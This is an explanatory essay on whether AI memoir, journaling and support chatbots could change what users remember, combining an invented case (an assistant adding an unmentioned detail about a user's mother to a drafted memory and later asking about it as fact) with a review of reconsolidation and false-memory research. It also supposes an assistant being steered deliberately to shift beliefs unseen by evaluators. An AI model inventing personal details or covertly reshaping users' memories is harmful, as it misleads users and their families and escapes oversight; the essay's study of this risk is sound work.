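# Could persuasive AI systems use recall to change what people remember and believe?

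## Memory, recall and the assistants that prompt it

A recall-prompting assistant is an AI system that asks people to describe past events and responds to what they say. Journaling apps, mental-health chatbots and memoir services now offer them. Psychologists have known since at least the 1930s that people partly rebuild a memory when they recall it, and some researchers think that recall also leaves the stored memory open to change for a while. If so, these assistants could alter what their users remember, and so what they believe or decide. Whether they could do this in practice depends on several claims about memory, suggestion and persuasion, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

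Ruth, an invented user, is 58 and is writing a memoir for her children with an AI assistant. It asks about a childhood holiday, and she describes a week at a lake when she was eight: rain on the cabin's tin roof, her father teaching her to row, a blister on her thumb. The assistant asks what the boat looked like and how the rowing felt, then drafts a paragraph in the first person. Nearly all of it comes from Ruth, but one sentence has her mother waiting in the car while Ruth and her father row, and Ruth never mentioned her mother. She thinks the paragraph reads well and saves it. A month later the assistant brings up the lake again and asks what her mother was like on holidays, given that her mother stayed in the car that day. Ruth pictures the car with its windows fogged and starts to answer.

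Nobody set out to mislead Ruth. The guess that her mother waited in the car was plausible and may even be right. If it is wrong, Ruth is beginning to form a false memory, which is a recollection of an event or detail that did not occur, or that occurred differently.

### From the lake to the telling

Encoding is the step at which an experience forms a memory. Ruth encoded the oars and the blister at the lake, and perhaps nothing about where her mother was. New memories are fragile, and consolidation is the process, lasting hours or longer, that makes them stable. *Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation* traces the idea to Müller and Pilzecker, who studied in 1900 how later learning disrupts the memory of nonsense syllables. Researchers now use the word both for the changes in connections between neurons that hold new information and for a slower process in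 which memories that depend on the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, come to depend on networks spread across the cortex.

*Has the concept of systems consolidation outlived its usefulness?* describes the classical view that interfering events can no longer disrupt a memory once its sensitive period has passed. On this view, Ruth's memory of her holiday would have been safe for half a century. According to the reconsolidation hypothesis, however, a reactivated memory becomes changeable for some hours and must stabilise again.

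Reactivation means bringing a stored memory back into an active state, by a reminder or by recall. *Engram neurons* describes the encoding specificity principle, which holds that people retrieve a memory more successfully when the cues and surroundings at recall match those at encoding. A question about rain on a tin roof may therefore bring back more of the lake than a request to describe the summer of 1976. Whoever chooses the questions has some influence over which memories a person recalls.

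People partly construct what they recall. *Familiar story structures possess an evolutionary edge in memory* describes the classic demonstration, published in 1932, in which the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people recall "War of the Ghosts", a Native American story from a culture they did not know. They changed the order of events, added causes they felt were missing and dropped what did not fit their schemas, meaning their expectations of how such stories go. Later researchers found the same pattern in people recalling alone and in pairs. Schemas also affect how people remember ordinary rooms. *Source Monitoring*, by Johnson and Mitchell, recounts a 1981 experiment in which Brewer and Treyens had people wait briefly in an office. Many later remembered seeing books, though there were none, and forgot a skull that had been in the room.

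A language model writes what would plausibly come next in a given kind of text, so the details it adds to a draft like Ruth's will tend to be expected ones, like the books in the office rather than the skull. Ruth would readily accept a detail such as her mother waiting in the car on a wet day, because it fits her own schemas.

Reconstruction has its uses. *Tracing memory suppression and transformation* points out that the mechanism people use to recall one holiday also lets them imagine the next. *Defending the narrative self* reports the view of the psychologists Schacter and Addis that many alterations in memory come from interpreting and updating an event in ways that serve the rememberer. A reconstructed memory can also be accurate. *Why might animals remember?* points out that although experimenters can reliably induce misremembering with certain procedures, this doesn't show that people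 misremember much in ordinary life. Since memory can be reconstructive without being wrong, the worry about assistants holds only if something in the way they work resembles the procedures that produce errors.

### How people judge where a detail came from

When Ruth pictures the fogged windows, the picture doesn't show whether it comes from 1976 or from last month's draft. Johnson and Mitchell give the standard account of how people decide where a memory came from, the source monitoring framework, which Johnson and other colleagues published in 1993. According to the framework, memories carry no label recording their origin, so people infer it from the qualities of what comes to mind. Memories of perceived events usually have more sights and sounds and a firmer sense of place and time, while memories of imagined events usually have more trace of the mental work of imagining. *Monitoring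 what is real* gives the example of someone who remembers a news story as sound without pictures and may conclude that it came from the radio. The method works on average, but the qualities of perceived and imagined events overlap, and some dreams are more vivid than some waking events.

People usually make these judgments quickly and without noticing, but they can also check more slowly. In one of Johnson and Mitchell's examples, a person clearly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, then recalls that Frank was out of town that week. Similarly, if Ruth remembered that the family had gone to the lake by train, she would have to reject the detail about the car. But people tend to save the slow check for cases where a mistake would matter, and a mistake in a pleasant paragraph of a family book doesn't seem serious.

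Source confusion is remembering something but misjudging where it came from. According to Johnson and Mitchell, it becomes more common when the possible sources resemble each other, when people apply loose standards in judging the source, and when they are distracted or short of time. The first condition is the most relevant here, because the draft describes the same afternoon as Ruth's memory, is written in her voice, and mentions her blister. If the framework is right, a detail the assistant inserts into a first-person draft should be harder to trace later than the same detail in a reply that clearly comes from the assistant. This prediction is inferred from a theory that predates these products, and it needs to be tested directly.

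Something close to Ruth's situation has happened to a real user. Li and Lan (2026), in *Remember You*, interviewed 26 people in China who had used "deadbots" for at least a month. Deadbots are chatbots that imitate a dead person, using material such as old messages and voice recordings. A 29-year-old woman showed an old photograph to the AI version of her grandmother. It replied that the wind was strong that day, and that as a girl she had refused to wear her scarf and had wound it around her grandmother's neck. The woman didn't remember this. She told the interviewers that she began to wonder whether she had forgotten it or the software had made it up.

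The case has some value as evidence because it occurred in private use, with no experimenter steering the conversation, but it shows only doubt. The woman noticed that the detail might be invented, which is successful source monitoring, and we can't know from an interview about one moment whether she would still notice a year later. Another participant in the study felt that talking to her AI grandmother had deepened memories that used to be vague. Li and Lan link such reports to the bots repeatedly returning fragments that users had typed in. They had no record of the original events to compare with, so "deepened" could mean more accurate, more vivid or only more familiar.

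### What the assistants do with a recalled event

An assistant can ask about a memory, reflect it back, summarise it, draft a text from it, store it, and bring it up again. Products differ in how many of these things they do and in how old the memories are.

Memoir services ask about the oldest memories. Storyworth, founded in 2013, sends a storyteller one question a week and prints the answers as a hardcover book. The company says it has collected 40 million stories, including typed answers and plain recordings. In early 2026 it added an AI interviewer that works by phone. According to Storyworth's *Share Stories Without Writing* (2026), the interviewer asks follow-up questions after the first answer to draw out details, context and emotion. On the same page, Storyworth advises families who do their own interviewing to ask about feelings and sensory details, with questions like "What did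 that morning feel like?" rather than "What happened that morning?"

This is sensible interviewing advice, but under the source monitoring framework it can make false memories harder to notice. Johnson and Mitchell report that people on average rate their false memories as having less perceptual detail than their true ones, so a lack of detail is one of the few clues that a memory may be false. A question about how the car looked would invite Ruth to fill in the detail whose absence might have warned her. The same kind of question about the boat, which she did see, does not have this problem and may well help.

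Journaling apps ask about more recent events. Day One, a diary app, has a feature that asks personalised questions about the user's day and turns the conversation into a journal entry (*Daily Chat*). Recent memories may be easier to change because they are still consolidating, and old ones because they have faded. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) reports that people more readily accept false information when it arrives long after the event, perhaps because they are worse at spotting the mismatch by then.

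The third group is chatbots for emotional support. Ash, made by Slingshot AI, and Tee, which the therapy provider Talkspace announced in June 2026, hold open-ended conversations by voice or text. Past events come up because users talk about their troubles, and the chatbots can question them quite insistently. A reviewer on Ash's App Store page complained that Ash ended every comment with a question meant to dig deeper.

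Reflecting back what users say and summarising it are central to the journaling and support products. Chrys Bader, a co-founder of the journaling app Rosebud, writes in *Meet Rosebud* (2025) that the app summarises each entry and returns it to the user "with key insights", then adds weekly summaries of the patterns it finds. Ash also offers weekly insights. A summary leaves things out and interprets the rest. The result is often reappraisal, in which an event takes on a new meaning but the remembered facts stay the same, and many people come to a journal or a therapist for that. A summary can also change a fact, and the user then sees the new meaning and the changed fact in the same few lines.

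Some assistants go further and write the account themselves. Storyworth says its *Magic Interviews* feature turns the phone call into a "polished narrative" and adds it to the memoir, where the storyteller can edit it. Remento, another memoir service, offers each recording as a transcript without the "ums" and "ahs", a story rewritten in the third person, or one rewritten in the first person. The company describes the first-person version "as if you had hired a ghostwriter", and users can adjust its length with a slider. Iloomi, a much smaller app, lets users regenerate a story with another tone or more detail. The user might have mentioned the extra detail in the first place, or the model might have invented it, and a reader of the finished story would struggle to tell which. Makers know that their models invent things. Ash's listing, for example, includes a warning that it "sometimes makes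 things up".

Some of these companies also keep what a user would need to check a story. Storyworth sells a plainer kind of call that goes into the memoir word for word, according to *Can I voice record my stories?* Remento keeps the original recording with every version of a story and prints a code in the book that links to it, according to its page *From recording to written story*. Ruth could go back and listen, but the sentence about the car hasn't given her a reason to.

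These systems differ from a ghostwriter in the last two steps, storing and asking again. Rosebud can draw on earlier entries whenever the user writes a new one, though its makers warn that it handles topics better than dates. Tee remembers past conversations, according to Talkspace's *A private place to talk about anything, at any time*, and Iloomi connects people and events across all the stories a user has told. Much depends on what the system keeps. Ruth's assistant can't mention the car in its next question if it works from the recording of her own words, but if it works from the saved draft, the invented sentence returns as a premise of that question, as if it were an established fact.

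### The worry as an argument

The case for worrying that persuasive AI systems could use recall to change what people remember and believe has five premises. The first four lead step by step from recall to belief, and the fifth compares this method with other ways of changing minds.

1. Recall makes a memory easier to change.
2. What an assistant says around recall can supply the change.
3. The change lasts.
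4. A changed memory changes beliefs or choices.
5. Influence through recall adds something to ordinary persuasion.

Premise 1 is true only if Ruth is more open to the sentence about the car after describing the lake than she would have been without describing it. Reconsolidation would make her more open, but so would any other effect of recall that made people more receptive to what comes next. In a fair test, researchers would give two groups the same false detail but ask only one group to recall the event beforehand.

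Premise 2 has the longest history. In 1974 Loftus and Palmer showed people films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they either "hit" or "smashed into" each other. Loftus and colleagues recount that "smashed" produced higher estimates of speed. A week later, the people who had heard that word were also more likely to say they had seen broken glass, though there was none. This is an early case of the misinformation effect, the drop in accuracy when people meet false details about an event after it has happened. The question both prompted the witnesses to recall the accident and introduced the suggestion, much as an assistant's follow-up question does, so the experiment can't separate premise 2 from premise 1. It also tested memories of strangers' cars on film, and people's memories of their own childhoods may be harder to change.

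Premise 3 requires a change in what Ruth remembers, and that change has to outlast the conversation. She might repeat the line about the car out of politeness, or because it is in the book, while knowing that she has no such memory. Assistants could make a change last longer than a single suggestion would, because they return to the subject and leave a text for her to reread.

Premise 4 is difficult to support because most details in a memoir matter to nobody. Ruth may come to believe that her mother sat out the rowing. This would be an autobiographical belief, the belief that an event happened to oneself, which can exist with or without a recollection of it. She might then decide that her mother was a distant parent and treat her differently now, or she might think no more about it. The premise needs evidence that people draw such conclusions from altered memories and act on them.

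Premise 5 concerns what an assistant achieves by prompting recall rather than arguing directly. An assistant could tell Ruth that her mother sounds distant and give reasons. If that changed her opinion just as much, influence through recall would be one more form of persuasion and no special cause for alarm.

If all five held, assistants could influence people without facing an ordinary defence, which is to ask who is making an argument and what they want. Ruth would have no one to ask about, because the evidence would seem to come from her own memory. This could happen without anyone intending it, as long as the model filled gaps fluently and the user liked the result, but whoever controlled the assistant could also do it on purpose. Evaluators who searched Ruth's transcripts for persuasive arguments would find none, and the effect might first appear a month later, in something she said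 herself. Her children would inherit the book and couldn't check it, because they have no memories of the lake.

Each premise could also fail on its own, with different results. If premise 1 failed, assistants could still plant errors through suggestion alone, and the recall would be incidental. If premise 4 failed, family histories would fill up with small mistakes, but people's opinions would not change. If only premise 5 failed, the influence would be real but would not need a separate theory, and the place to start would be the safeguards that protect people from persuasive AI in general.

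## Reconsolidation: does recall reopen a stored memory?

The theory of reconsolidation is the best-known reason to think that recall makes a memory easier to change. If it is right, Ruth encountered the sentence about the car while her memory of the lake was unstable. The theory grew out of experiments on rats that had learned to fear a sound. Psychologists then looked for the same process in people, but other laboratories have had trouble replicating many of their findings.

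### A day-old fear

*Memory reconsolidation in aversive and appetitive settings* describes an early experiment, from 1968, in which Misanin and colleagues taught animals to fear a burst of noise by pairing it with a foot shock. Passing a current through the animals' brains straight after training disrupted the memory, but doing so a day later did not, as consolidation theory predicts. However, the current did disrupt the memory a day later if the experimenters played the noise again just before it.

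Bellfy and Kwapis (2020), in *Molecular Mechanisms of Reconsolidation-Dependent Memory Updating*, write that researchers had essentially forgotten this finding by 2000, when Nader, Schafe and LeDoux reported a similar one using a more precise method. On the first day they played rats a tone followed by a foot shock, and the rats learned to freeze at the tone. A day later they put some of the rats in an unfamiliar box and played the tone without the shock. These rats froze, which showed that they remembered. Immediately afterwards the experimenters infused anisomycin, a drug that stops cells making new protein, into the amygdala, a part of the brain that fear memories depend on. Other rats received the fluid without the drug. On the third day the experimenters played the tone again and measured how much the rats froze.

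Rats that had received both the reminder and the drug froze less than the others. The drug had no such effect on rats that had not heard the tone on the second day, so it hadn't simply damaged the amygdala. The tone alone did not weaken the fear in rats that received the plain fluid. A new memory needs new protein to consolidate, and the day-old memory seemed to need new protein again after the tone reactivated it. Nader and colleagues concluded that reactivation had returned the memory to an unstable state, and that the drug had prevented it from stabilising again. According to Bellfy and Kwapis, researchers have since reported similar effects in animals as different as crabs, snails and honeybees.

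Ruth's case differs from this experiment because the drug took away a fear, whereas the assistant would have to add a detail. Also, the experiment measured freezing, and a rat that stops freezing may have lost the memory or may just be unable to retrieve it.

### What a true case should look like

Nader and colleagues' reminder contained two surprises: the tone came in an unfamiliar box, and no shock followed it. Bellfy and Kwapis report that when later experimenters repeated the familiar pairing in the familiar place, reconsolidation did not occur. They also describe an experiment by Rossato and colleagues in which animals explored two objects and, the next day, found one of them replaced by a new one. Anisomycin given after this second visit disrupted memory for both the old and new objects. When the animals found the same two objects on the second day, the drug had no effect. Because of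 results like these, many researchers think reconsolidation needs prediction error, a mismatch between what a reminder leads someone to expect and what happens.

Whether a reminder is surprising depends on what the person learned before. Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues (2022), in *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation*, describe earlier work in which people saw an image three times and received an electric shock either every time or only once. A day later everyone saw the image once more, with a shock, and took propranolol, a drug that blocks some effects of adrenaline. The drug reduced the fear only in people who had received a single shock during learning, while the others had been shocked every time and so expected the reminder.

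A convincing demonstration of reconsolidation in people must meet several conditions. The memory must already have consolidated, or the experiment would show only that new memories are fragile. The reminder must reactivate the memory and contain some mismatch with what the person expects. New material, or a drug, must arrive within the few hours for which the memory is supposed to stay unstable. The effect should appear only after a delay, because restabilising takes time. The experiment also needs a comparison group that receives the new material without the reminder. *A reminder before extinction strengthens episodic memory via reconsolidation* treats dependence on a reminder and on the passage of time as critical criteria.

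These conditions distinguish some of the products from others. If a journaling app's summary changed a user's memory of that day's lunch, this would not be reconsolidation, because the memory would still be consolidating for the first time. Ruth's memory of her holiday has had fifty years to consolidate, but its age may make it harder to change. Bellfy and Kwapis list a memory's age and strength among the boundary conditions, meaning circumstances in which reconsolidation fails to occur. Old fear memories and strong ones both tend to resist change.

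### Twenty objects and a blue basket

Most drugs that block reconsolidation in animals are too toxic to give to people, as *Memory Integration as a Challenge to the Consolidation/Reconsolidation Hypothesis* points out. Researchers who study human memory have therefore often used new learning instead, reasoning that it could interfere with an unstable memory. These experiments are also closer to what an assistant does, because they give people new information rather than a drug.

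*Reconsolidation of episodic memories* (Hupbach, Gomez and colleagues, 2007) reports the best-known experiment on human event memory. On a Monday, an experimenter took twenty unrelated objects, including a balloon, a sponge and a whistle, out of a bag and placed them one by one in a blue basket. Student participants named each object and then tried to recall them all. They repeated this until they recalled seventeen or had tried four times.

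On Wednesday, the same experimenter showed one group the empty basket and asked whether they remembered it and what they had done with it. The experimenter stopped anyone who began to list the objects. A second group met a new experimenter in a different room and heard nothing about Monday. Both groups then learned a second list of twenty objects, which were laid out together on a table so that the procedure would not remind anyone of the basket. A third group stayed away that day. On Friday, everyone returned to the first experimenter and tried to recall Monday's objects.

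The three groups recalled about the same number of correct objects. But the people who had seen the basket on Wednesday also named many objects from the second list, while the other two groups named few or none. The reminder had apparently added to the memory without removing anything from it. The experiment matters for assistants because the same kind of addition would have to happen to Ruth's memory of the lake.

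To check whether the timing fitted the theory, Hupbach and colleagues repeated the experiment with new participants but tested them on the Wednesday, straight after the second list. With or without a reminder, people included few objects from that list when recalling Monday's. In a third experiment, the researchers waited until Friday and asked for the second list instead. If the reminder had made people muddle the two lists, they should have recalled objects from Monday's list as part of Wednesday's. People in the reminded group made only about one such error each, out of a possible twenty. Hupbach and colleagues took the delay and the one-way direction of the errors as signs that the first memory had opened and absorbed new items.

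However, each group had only twelve people, and the reminder combined the basket, the question, the same experimenter and the same room. The unreminded group had none of these. In a follow-up, *Episodic memory reconsolidation*, people took a recognition test and said which session each object came from. The reminded group gave the wrong session for objects from the second set, while the unreminded group rarely did. So the effect did not depend on free recall, but this result alone doesn't show what had happened to the stored memory.

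Schwabe and Wolf (2009), in *New Episodic Learning Interferes with the Reconsolidation of Autobiographical Memories*, tested something closer to what memoir services ask people to do. Participants recalled neutral and emotional experiences from their own past and immediately afterwards memorised a story. A week later they remembered the neutral experiences less well, but not the emotional ones. Memorising the story had no effect on people who hadn't recalled the experiences first. This is one of the better reasons to take the theory seriously for personal memories. But participants lost details of their own experiences and did not add details from the story. The experiment therefore supports the worry that an assistant could weaken a memory after recall, but not that it could insert new content.

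### Which results others could repeat

At face value, the evidence for Hupbach's effect looks strong. Scully, Napper and Hupbach pooled eight estimates of the effect in 2017. *The time window of reconsolidation* (Parks, Mohawk and colleagues, 2022) reports their average as a Cohen's d of 1.03. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group, and psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. However, Hupbach co-wrote the pooled analysis, and pooling estimates can't correct for unpublished experiments.

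In a better check, Parks and colleagues repeated Hupbach's first two experiments almost exactly in an independent laboratory. They tested 132 people, with 22 per group, nearly twice as many per group as in the original. When they waited two days before testing, the reminded group again named more objects from the wrong list (d = 1.01). These data were about 39 times as likely if the reminder had an effect as if it had none. When they tested on the same day, there was no significant difference, as in the original.

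In the original study, these errors seemed to depend entirely on the reminder. Here, people who had received no reminder also named more of the wrong objects in the delayed test than people who had never learned the second list. New learning affected their recall without any deliberate reactivation, and the reminder increased the errors further. This is closer than the original result to what one would expect in an ordinary conversation.

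Other attempts have been less successful. Tay, Bolt and colleagues (2023), in *Reminder-dependent alterations in long-term declarative memory expression*, first ran a version with pictures of objects and 30 people. Only the reminded group mistakenly named pictures from the second list when recalling the first. When the researchers retested 18 participants eight weeks later, the errors persisted, though there were fewer. This is some of the only evidence that the effect lasts longer than a few days. But when the same laboratory tested 108 people, the reminded and unreminded groups made similar numbers of errors. The reminder instead protected memory of the first list, and the reminded group recalled more of its pictures.

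In the larger experiment, people saw each picture for four seconds instead of the fifteen used in the smaller one, and the reminded group returned to the same room and experimenter without hearing the question about the first day. Either change could matter. However, Tay and colleagues found the protective pattern again with quite different material. They taught 109 people Swahili translations of English words and, two days later, Maori translations of the same words. Learning Maori impaired later recall of the Swahili, except in people who had taken a Swahili test first. Recall had made the memory harder to disturb, which is the opposite of retrieval-enhanced suggestibility, where recalling an event first can make people more likely to adopt false details they meet later.

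Klingmüller, Caplan and Sommer had already reported in *Intrusions in episodic memory* that replicating Hupbach's central result was "not straightforward". They obtained the errors only after making one of the settings very distinctive. Tay and colleagues question that study's comparison group, because its members had met the same experimenter and heard the reminder question, only in another room. The objection is reasonable, but it also means that much of the effect may depend on the room.

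In the basket experiments, reminded and unreminded people may have approached the final test differently. Comparing reminded and unreminded memories within the same person removes that possibility. Levy, Mika and colleagues (2018) reported three such experiments in *Behavioral reconsolidation interference with episodic memory within-subjects is elusive*. They found no sign that a reminder made new learning more disruptive, and their statistics supported the absence of an effect. *Behavioural reconsolidation interference not observed in a within-subjects design* reports three more, two of which used stories and asked for free recall. None of the six experiments found the effect. They mainly tested whether memories were weakened, rather than whether people mixed in items from a second list, so they are stronger evidence against Schwabe and Wolf's kind of result than against Hupbach's.

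van Schie, van Veen and colleagues (2017), in *Modification of episodic memories by novel learning*, tried to repeat an experiment by Wichert, Wolf and Schwabe, in which new pictures had impaired memory for old ones only if people recalled the old ones first. The repeat divided 96 students into four groups. All of them studied 60 pictures. A week later, one group recalled these pictures and then learned 60 new ones, one group only recalled, one only learned, and one stayed at home. The next day everyone saw a long series of pictures and said which came from the first session.

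Accuracy was the percentage of old pictures people recognised minus the percentage of other pictures they wrongly accepted. People who had recalled the old pictures and then learned new ones scored 64 per cent. Those who had only learned new ones scored 66 per cent, and the two groups that had learned nothing new scored 73 and 76. New learning lowered accuracy, and recalling the old pictures first added little or nothing to the harm. A small effect of recall can't be ruled out, because the data were about twice as likely if recall worsened memory as if it did not. But new learning also appeared to harm memory for pictures that people had failed to recall during the reminder, although the theory predicts that those memories should have stayed closed to change.

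### Skills, fears and rats

The basket experiment built on an earlier one about a skill. In 2003 Walker and colleagues taught people to tap a short sequence with their fingers. A day later, people who briefly practised it before learning a second sequence later performed the first one less accurately than people who had not practised. Few human experiments had shown a loss so similar to the one in rats. In 2016 Hardwicke, Taqi and Shanks tried seven times to reproduce this loss, in four close repeats with 64 people and three variations with 48. None succeeded, whether they tested the tapping or people's ability to recall the sequence. The entry *Dissociable stages of human memory consolidation and reconsolidation* in FORRT's public list of replications records no other attempt.

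In Discover's *Does Memory Reconsolidation Exist?*, Hardwicke said that one failed replication doesn't necessarily refute a theory, but that "a significant crack has appeared in its foundations". He added that many other human studies lack vital control groups or show effects of a different kind from those in animals. Hupbach's intrusions are an example of the second problem, because the students still remembered their list but added some objects to it, whereas the rats lost a fear. Further argument is needed to show that both results come from the same process.

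Fear experiments should be the easiest place to find reconsolidation in people, because they copy the rat procedure most closely. Merel Kindt's Amsterdam laboratory had one of the most precise results. Sevenster and colleagues showed people an image that brought an electric shock every second time. A day later, some people saw the image once without a shock, which didn't surprise them because they expected the first showing to be safe. Others saw it twice without a shock, which surprised them once, and others four times, which surprised them several times. Everyone then took propranolol. The next day, fear had fallen sharply in the group surprised once but remained in the other two. A memory seemed to open only within a narrow range of surprise, and too much new information seemed to close it again or prevent it from opening.

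Stemerding and colleagues, from the same laboratory, repeated the experiment with 91 people and did not find the effect. They measured fear by comparing how strongly people blinked at a sudden noise while looking at the image paired with shocks and while looking at a second image that never brought a shock. At the start of the final session, none of the three groups reacted more strongly to the first image than to the safe one, mostly because their reactions to the safe one had risen. The comparison groups should still have been afraid, so the failure is hard to interpret. But when the researchers then gave everyone a few unexpected shocks, the fear returned equally in all three groups, including the one whose memory the drug should have weakened.

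Another method gives a single reminder before extinction, which means showing the frightening cue many times without a shock. Schiller and colleagues reported in 2010 that fear was less likely to return if the reminder came shortly before extinction. According to Bellfy and Kwapis, Chalkia and colleagues failed to replicate this ten years later and found that the original result depended heavily on which participants Schiller's team had excluded. The July 2026 review *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* reports that only a minority of later studies have replicated the 2010 result. In one study of 244 people, fear returned whether or not they had received the reminder.

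*Mapping memory at scale*, another review from July 2026, also finds uneven results: giving propranolol around the time of recall produced encouraging results in healthy volunteers but mixed outcomes in trials of people with post-traumatic stress disorder. If therapists can't reliably weaken a memory with a drug, a chosen patient and a planned session, it would be surprising if a chatbot could do so with a follow-up question. But therapists are trying to change severe, well-rehearsed fears, which might be much harder to alter than a memory of where someone's mother was one rainy afternoon.

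Even the rat evidence has become less secure. In *Lack of drug-induced post-retrieval amnesia for auditory fear memories in rats*, Luyten, Schnell and colleagues tested whether a drug given after a reminder would weaken rats' fear of a sound, the kind of result that started the field, and found no such effect. There is also evidence that publication bias, the tendency to publish positive results more often than negative ones, has made the effect look larger than it is in experiments on rodents' fear of places. Positive results still appear. In *Ayahuasca Impairs Fear Memory Reconsolidation and Promotes Rapid Structural Plasticity*, an October 2026 study, rodents froze less in a later test if they had received the psychedelic brew ayahuasca either twenty minutes before a reminder or three hours after it.

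These results make it hard to believe that reactivation regularly opens memories in a way that experimenters can exploit, though it could still do so in some circumstances. Several laboratories have reproduced the errors Hupbach found, and these need an explanation whether or not reconsolidation causes them.

### Explanations that leave the memory closed

The simplest alternative is interference, in which two memories compete during recall. Howe et al. (2020) explain how this could produce Hupbach's result. Reminding people on Wednesday of Monday's session brings the setting of the first list back to mind, and the new objects become linked to that setting as well as to Wednesday's. When the experimenter asks for the first list on Friday, people think back to its setting, and objects from both lists come to mind.

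This also explains why the errors run in one direction. The second list is linked to both sessions, but the first list is linked only to its own, so asking for the second list brings back few objects from the first. The original memory of the balloon and the whistle is unchanged, but the same cue now retrieves a second set of objects too. *Computational Constraints in Cognitive Theories of Forgetting* compares reconsolidation with a related idea, that people confuse memories poorly separated in time. Recalling Monday's session on Wednesday could make the two sessions harder to tell apart.

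The errors appear only after a delay, which Parks and colleagues regard as a serious problem for the rival accounts, because competition between memories should occur on the same day too. But they also discuss an explanation that Sederberg and colleagues proposed in 2011. When the test comes straight after the second list, people can recognise an object as something they saw a few minutes ago and leave it out. Two days later, they no longer have this clue. The wrong object may come to mind equally often on both days but be reported only on the second. Parks and colleagues suggest testing this by making the two lists equally strong, or by giving people a demanding task that keeps them from checking their answers.

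Something similar could happen to Ruth without her memory of the lake ever becoming unstable. On the day she read the draft, she could have said that the sentence about the car came from the assistant. A month later, the sentence may come to mind just as easily, but her memory of reading it may have faded.

Another group of explanations concerns how well a person's state during recall matches their state during learning. Kiley and Parks (2022), in *Mechanisms of Memory Updating*, describe an experiment on rats by Gisquet-Verrier and colleagues. As usual, a protein blocker given after a reminder seemed to cause amnesia. But when the rats received the drug again before the final test, they remembered. The drugged state appeared to have become part of the memory, so rats without the drug could not retrieve what they had learned. If this is right, in at least some of the classic experiments the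 drug made the memory hard to retrieve without erasing it.

Kiley and Parks tested the same idea in people by changing their mood. In two experiments with 64 students each, everyone learned two lists of words on successive days and took a test on the third, always in the same room and with the same experimenter. The room alone should have reactivated everyone's memory of the first list. Before some sessions, participants spent ten minutes writing about one of the saddest events of their lives, and in other sessions they read about geography. Kiley and Parks then counted how many words from the second list appeared in recall of the first, and subtracted the number from the first list that appeared in recall of the second.

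The one-way pattern appeared only when people's mood was the same on all three days, whether neutral or sad. According to reconsolidation theory, mood should not have mattered. The results are less decisive than they appear, because they rely partly on finding no significant effect in small groups of sixteen, and mood did not affect how many correct words people recalled. Parks worked on both this study, which supports reconsolidation's rival, and the successful repeat of Hupbach's experiments, which supports reconsolidation and also appeared in 2022.

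*Controlling unwanted memories*, a review from August 2025, still interprets Hupbach's errors as a sign that reconsolidation brings new information into an old memory, and it interprets a study of false details about a museum tour the same way. This interpretation remains possible, but results that interference can also explain aren't strong evidence for reconsolidation.

If reconsolidation rewrote Ruth's memory, the version without her mother in the car may be gone. If instead two memories are competing, the original is still there, and the right cue might bring it back. For example, an old photograph of all three of them in the boat might help her remember the original, as well as correct her.

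### Was the memory ever unstable?

Defenders of the theory usually respond to failed experiments by saying that the memory never became unstable. As *Memory destabilization is critical for the success of the reactivation–extinction procedure* points out, someone can recall a memory perfectly well without destabilising it. A study in which the memory stayed stable therefore can't show what happens to unstable ones. The reply is reasonable, since most processes in the body need particular conditions.

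It is hard to tell whether a reminder destabilised a memory. Researchers normally try to interfere with the memory and see whether it changes. If it does, they conclude that it was unstable, and if it doesn't, they can conclude that it stayed stable. If every negative result is explained this way, none can count against the theory. Stemerding and colleagues acknowledge that the only behavioural sign of destabilisation in humans is the success of the whole procedure.

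Almost any result is also compatible with the theory, because a reminder could harm a memory, help it or leave it unchanged. Hupbach and colleagues state that the theory does not predict the direction of the change. A reactivated memory might grow weaker or absorb new items, and *Repeated Labilization-Reconsolidation Processes Strengthen Declarative Memory in Humans* treats strengthening by repeated reminders as another outcome. Tay and colleagues found that reminded people resisted interference, and they suggest that even this protection might come from reconsolidation.

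Researchers can test the reply by stating in advance which reminders should open a memory and which should not, then seeing whether the pattern appears. Sevenster and colleagues did this with no surprise, one surprise and several, which made their result impressive and the failure to replicate it damaging. The replication may have failed because the surprise never happened, since people's expectations of a shock did not fall as they had in the original. Stemerding and colleagues looked separately at the 13 people in the one-surprise group whose expectations did fall, and found that their fear was no different from that of the other 18. These are small numbers, and nobody knows how large a change in expectation would be enough to open a memory. But this is the right kind of check, because expectations were measured separately from fear, the outcome.

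Sinclair and Barense (2018), in *Surprise and destabilize*, applied a similar idea to memories of events. They reminded people of videos they had seen before, and sometimes interrupted a video before the part people were waiting for. The interruptions led to more false memories, as the theory predicts. This experiment is more relevant to assistants than those that used electric shocks. But a surprise might also make people pay closer attention to whatever comes next, so the same comparisons are needed here as for the other findings to tell whether the old memory became unstable or people just learned the new material well.

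In animals, researchers can look for signs of destabilisation in the brain. Bellfy and Kwapis describe destabilisation as requiring cells to break down existing protein before they build more. *How Fear Memory is Updated*, a review from April 2025, reports that markers of this breakdown increase after animals retrieve a fear memory. If such a marker reliably separated memories that later changed from those that did not, researchers could test the defenders' reply. But Tay and colleagues write that no reliable marker of destabilisation exists, and the review describes the molecular evidence on how reconsolidation relates to extinction as still unclear. Even with a reliable marker, no one could take these measurements in a living person's brain during a conversation.

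The idea that boundary conditions explain the failed human experiments can be tested in principle, more easily in rats than in people, but no test has yet shown that they do. Van Schie and colleagues ask whether undiscovered boundary conditions might explain their own result, which is possible. But each added condition narrows the circumstances in which the theory applies. If careful experimenters often fail to trigger reconsolidation, it is unlikely to happen whenever a person talks to an app.

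### What an assistant could know

If reconsolidation does occur in people under the right conditions, and someone wanted an assistant to use it on Ruth, the assistant would need to know how strong her memory of the lake is. It has only her description, and she may have told the story every Christmas or not thought about it since 1976. The assistant would also need to surprise her, but only a little, so it would have to know what she expected. A question about the boat probably wouldn't surprise her. A question that mentioned a mother waiting in the car might, if Ruth noticed that she had never told the assistant about her mother.

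The type of reminder may also limit what a chatbot can do. Kiley and Parks report that returning people to the original room has consistently worked in experiments like Hupbach's, while other reminders have not. A chatbot can ask about the cabin but can't take anyone back to it. Words may sometimes be enough, since Schwabe and Wolf's participants recalled their own experiences away from where they had happened. But that result concerns forgetting, and there is much less evidence for it than for the effect of returning to the room.

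Timing is the only condition the assistant can easily meet. Every time it produces a draft, it puts new material in front of Ruth within minutes of her recalling the lake. But it could not tell whether the memory had reopened. If she mentions the car a month later, her memory may have changed, she may have forgotten where she got that detail, or she may have just reread her own book.

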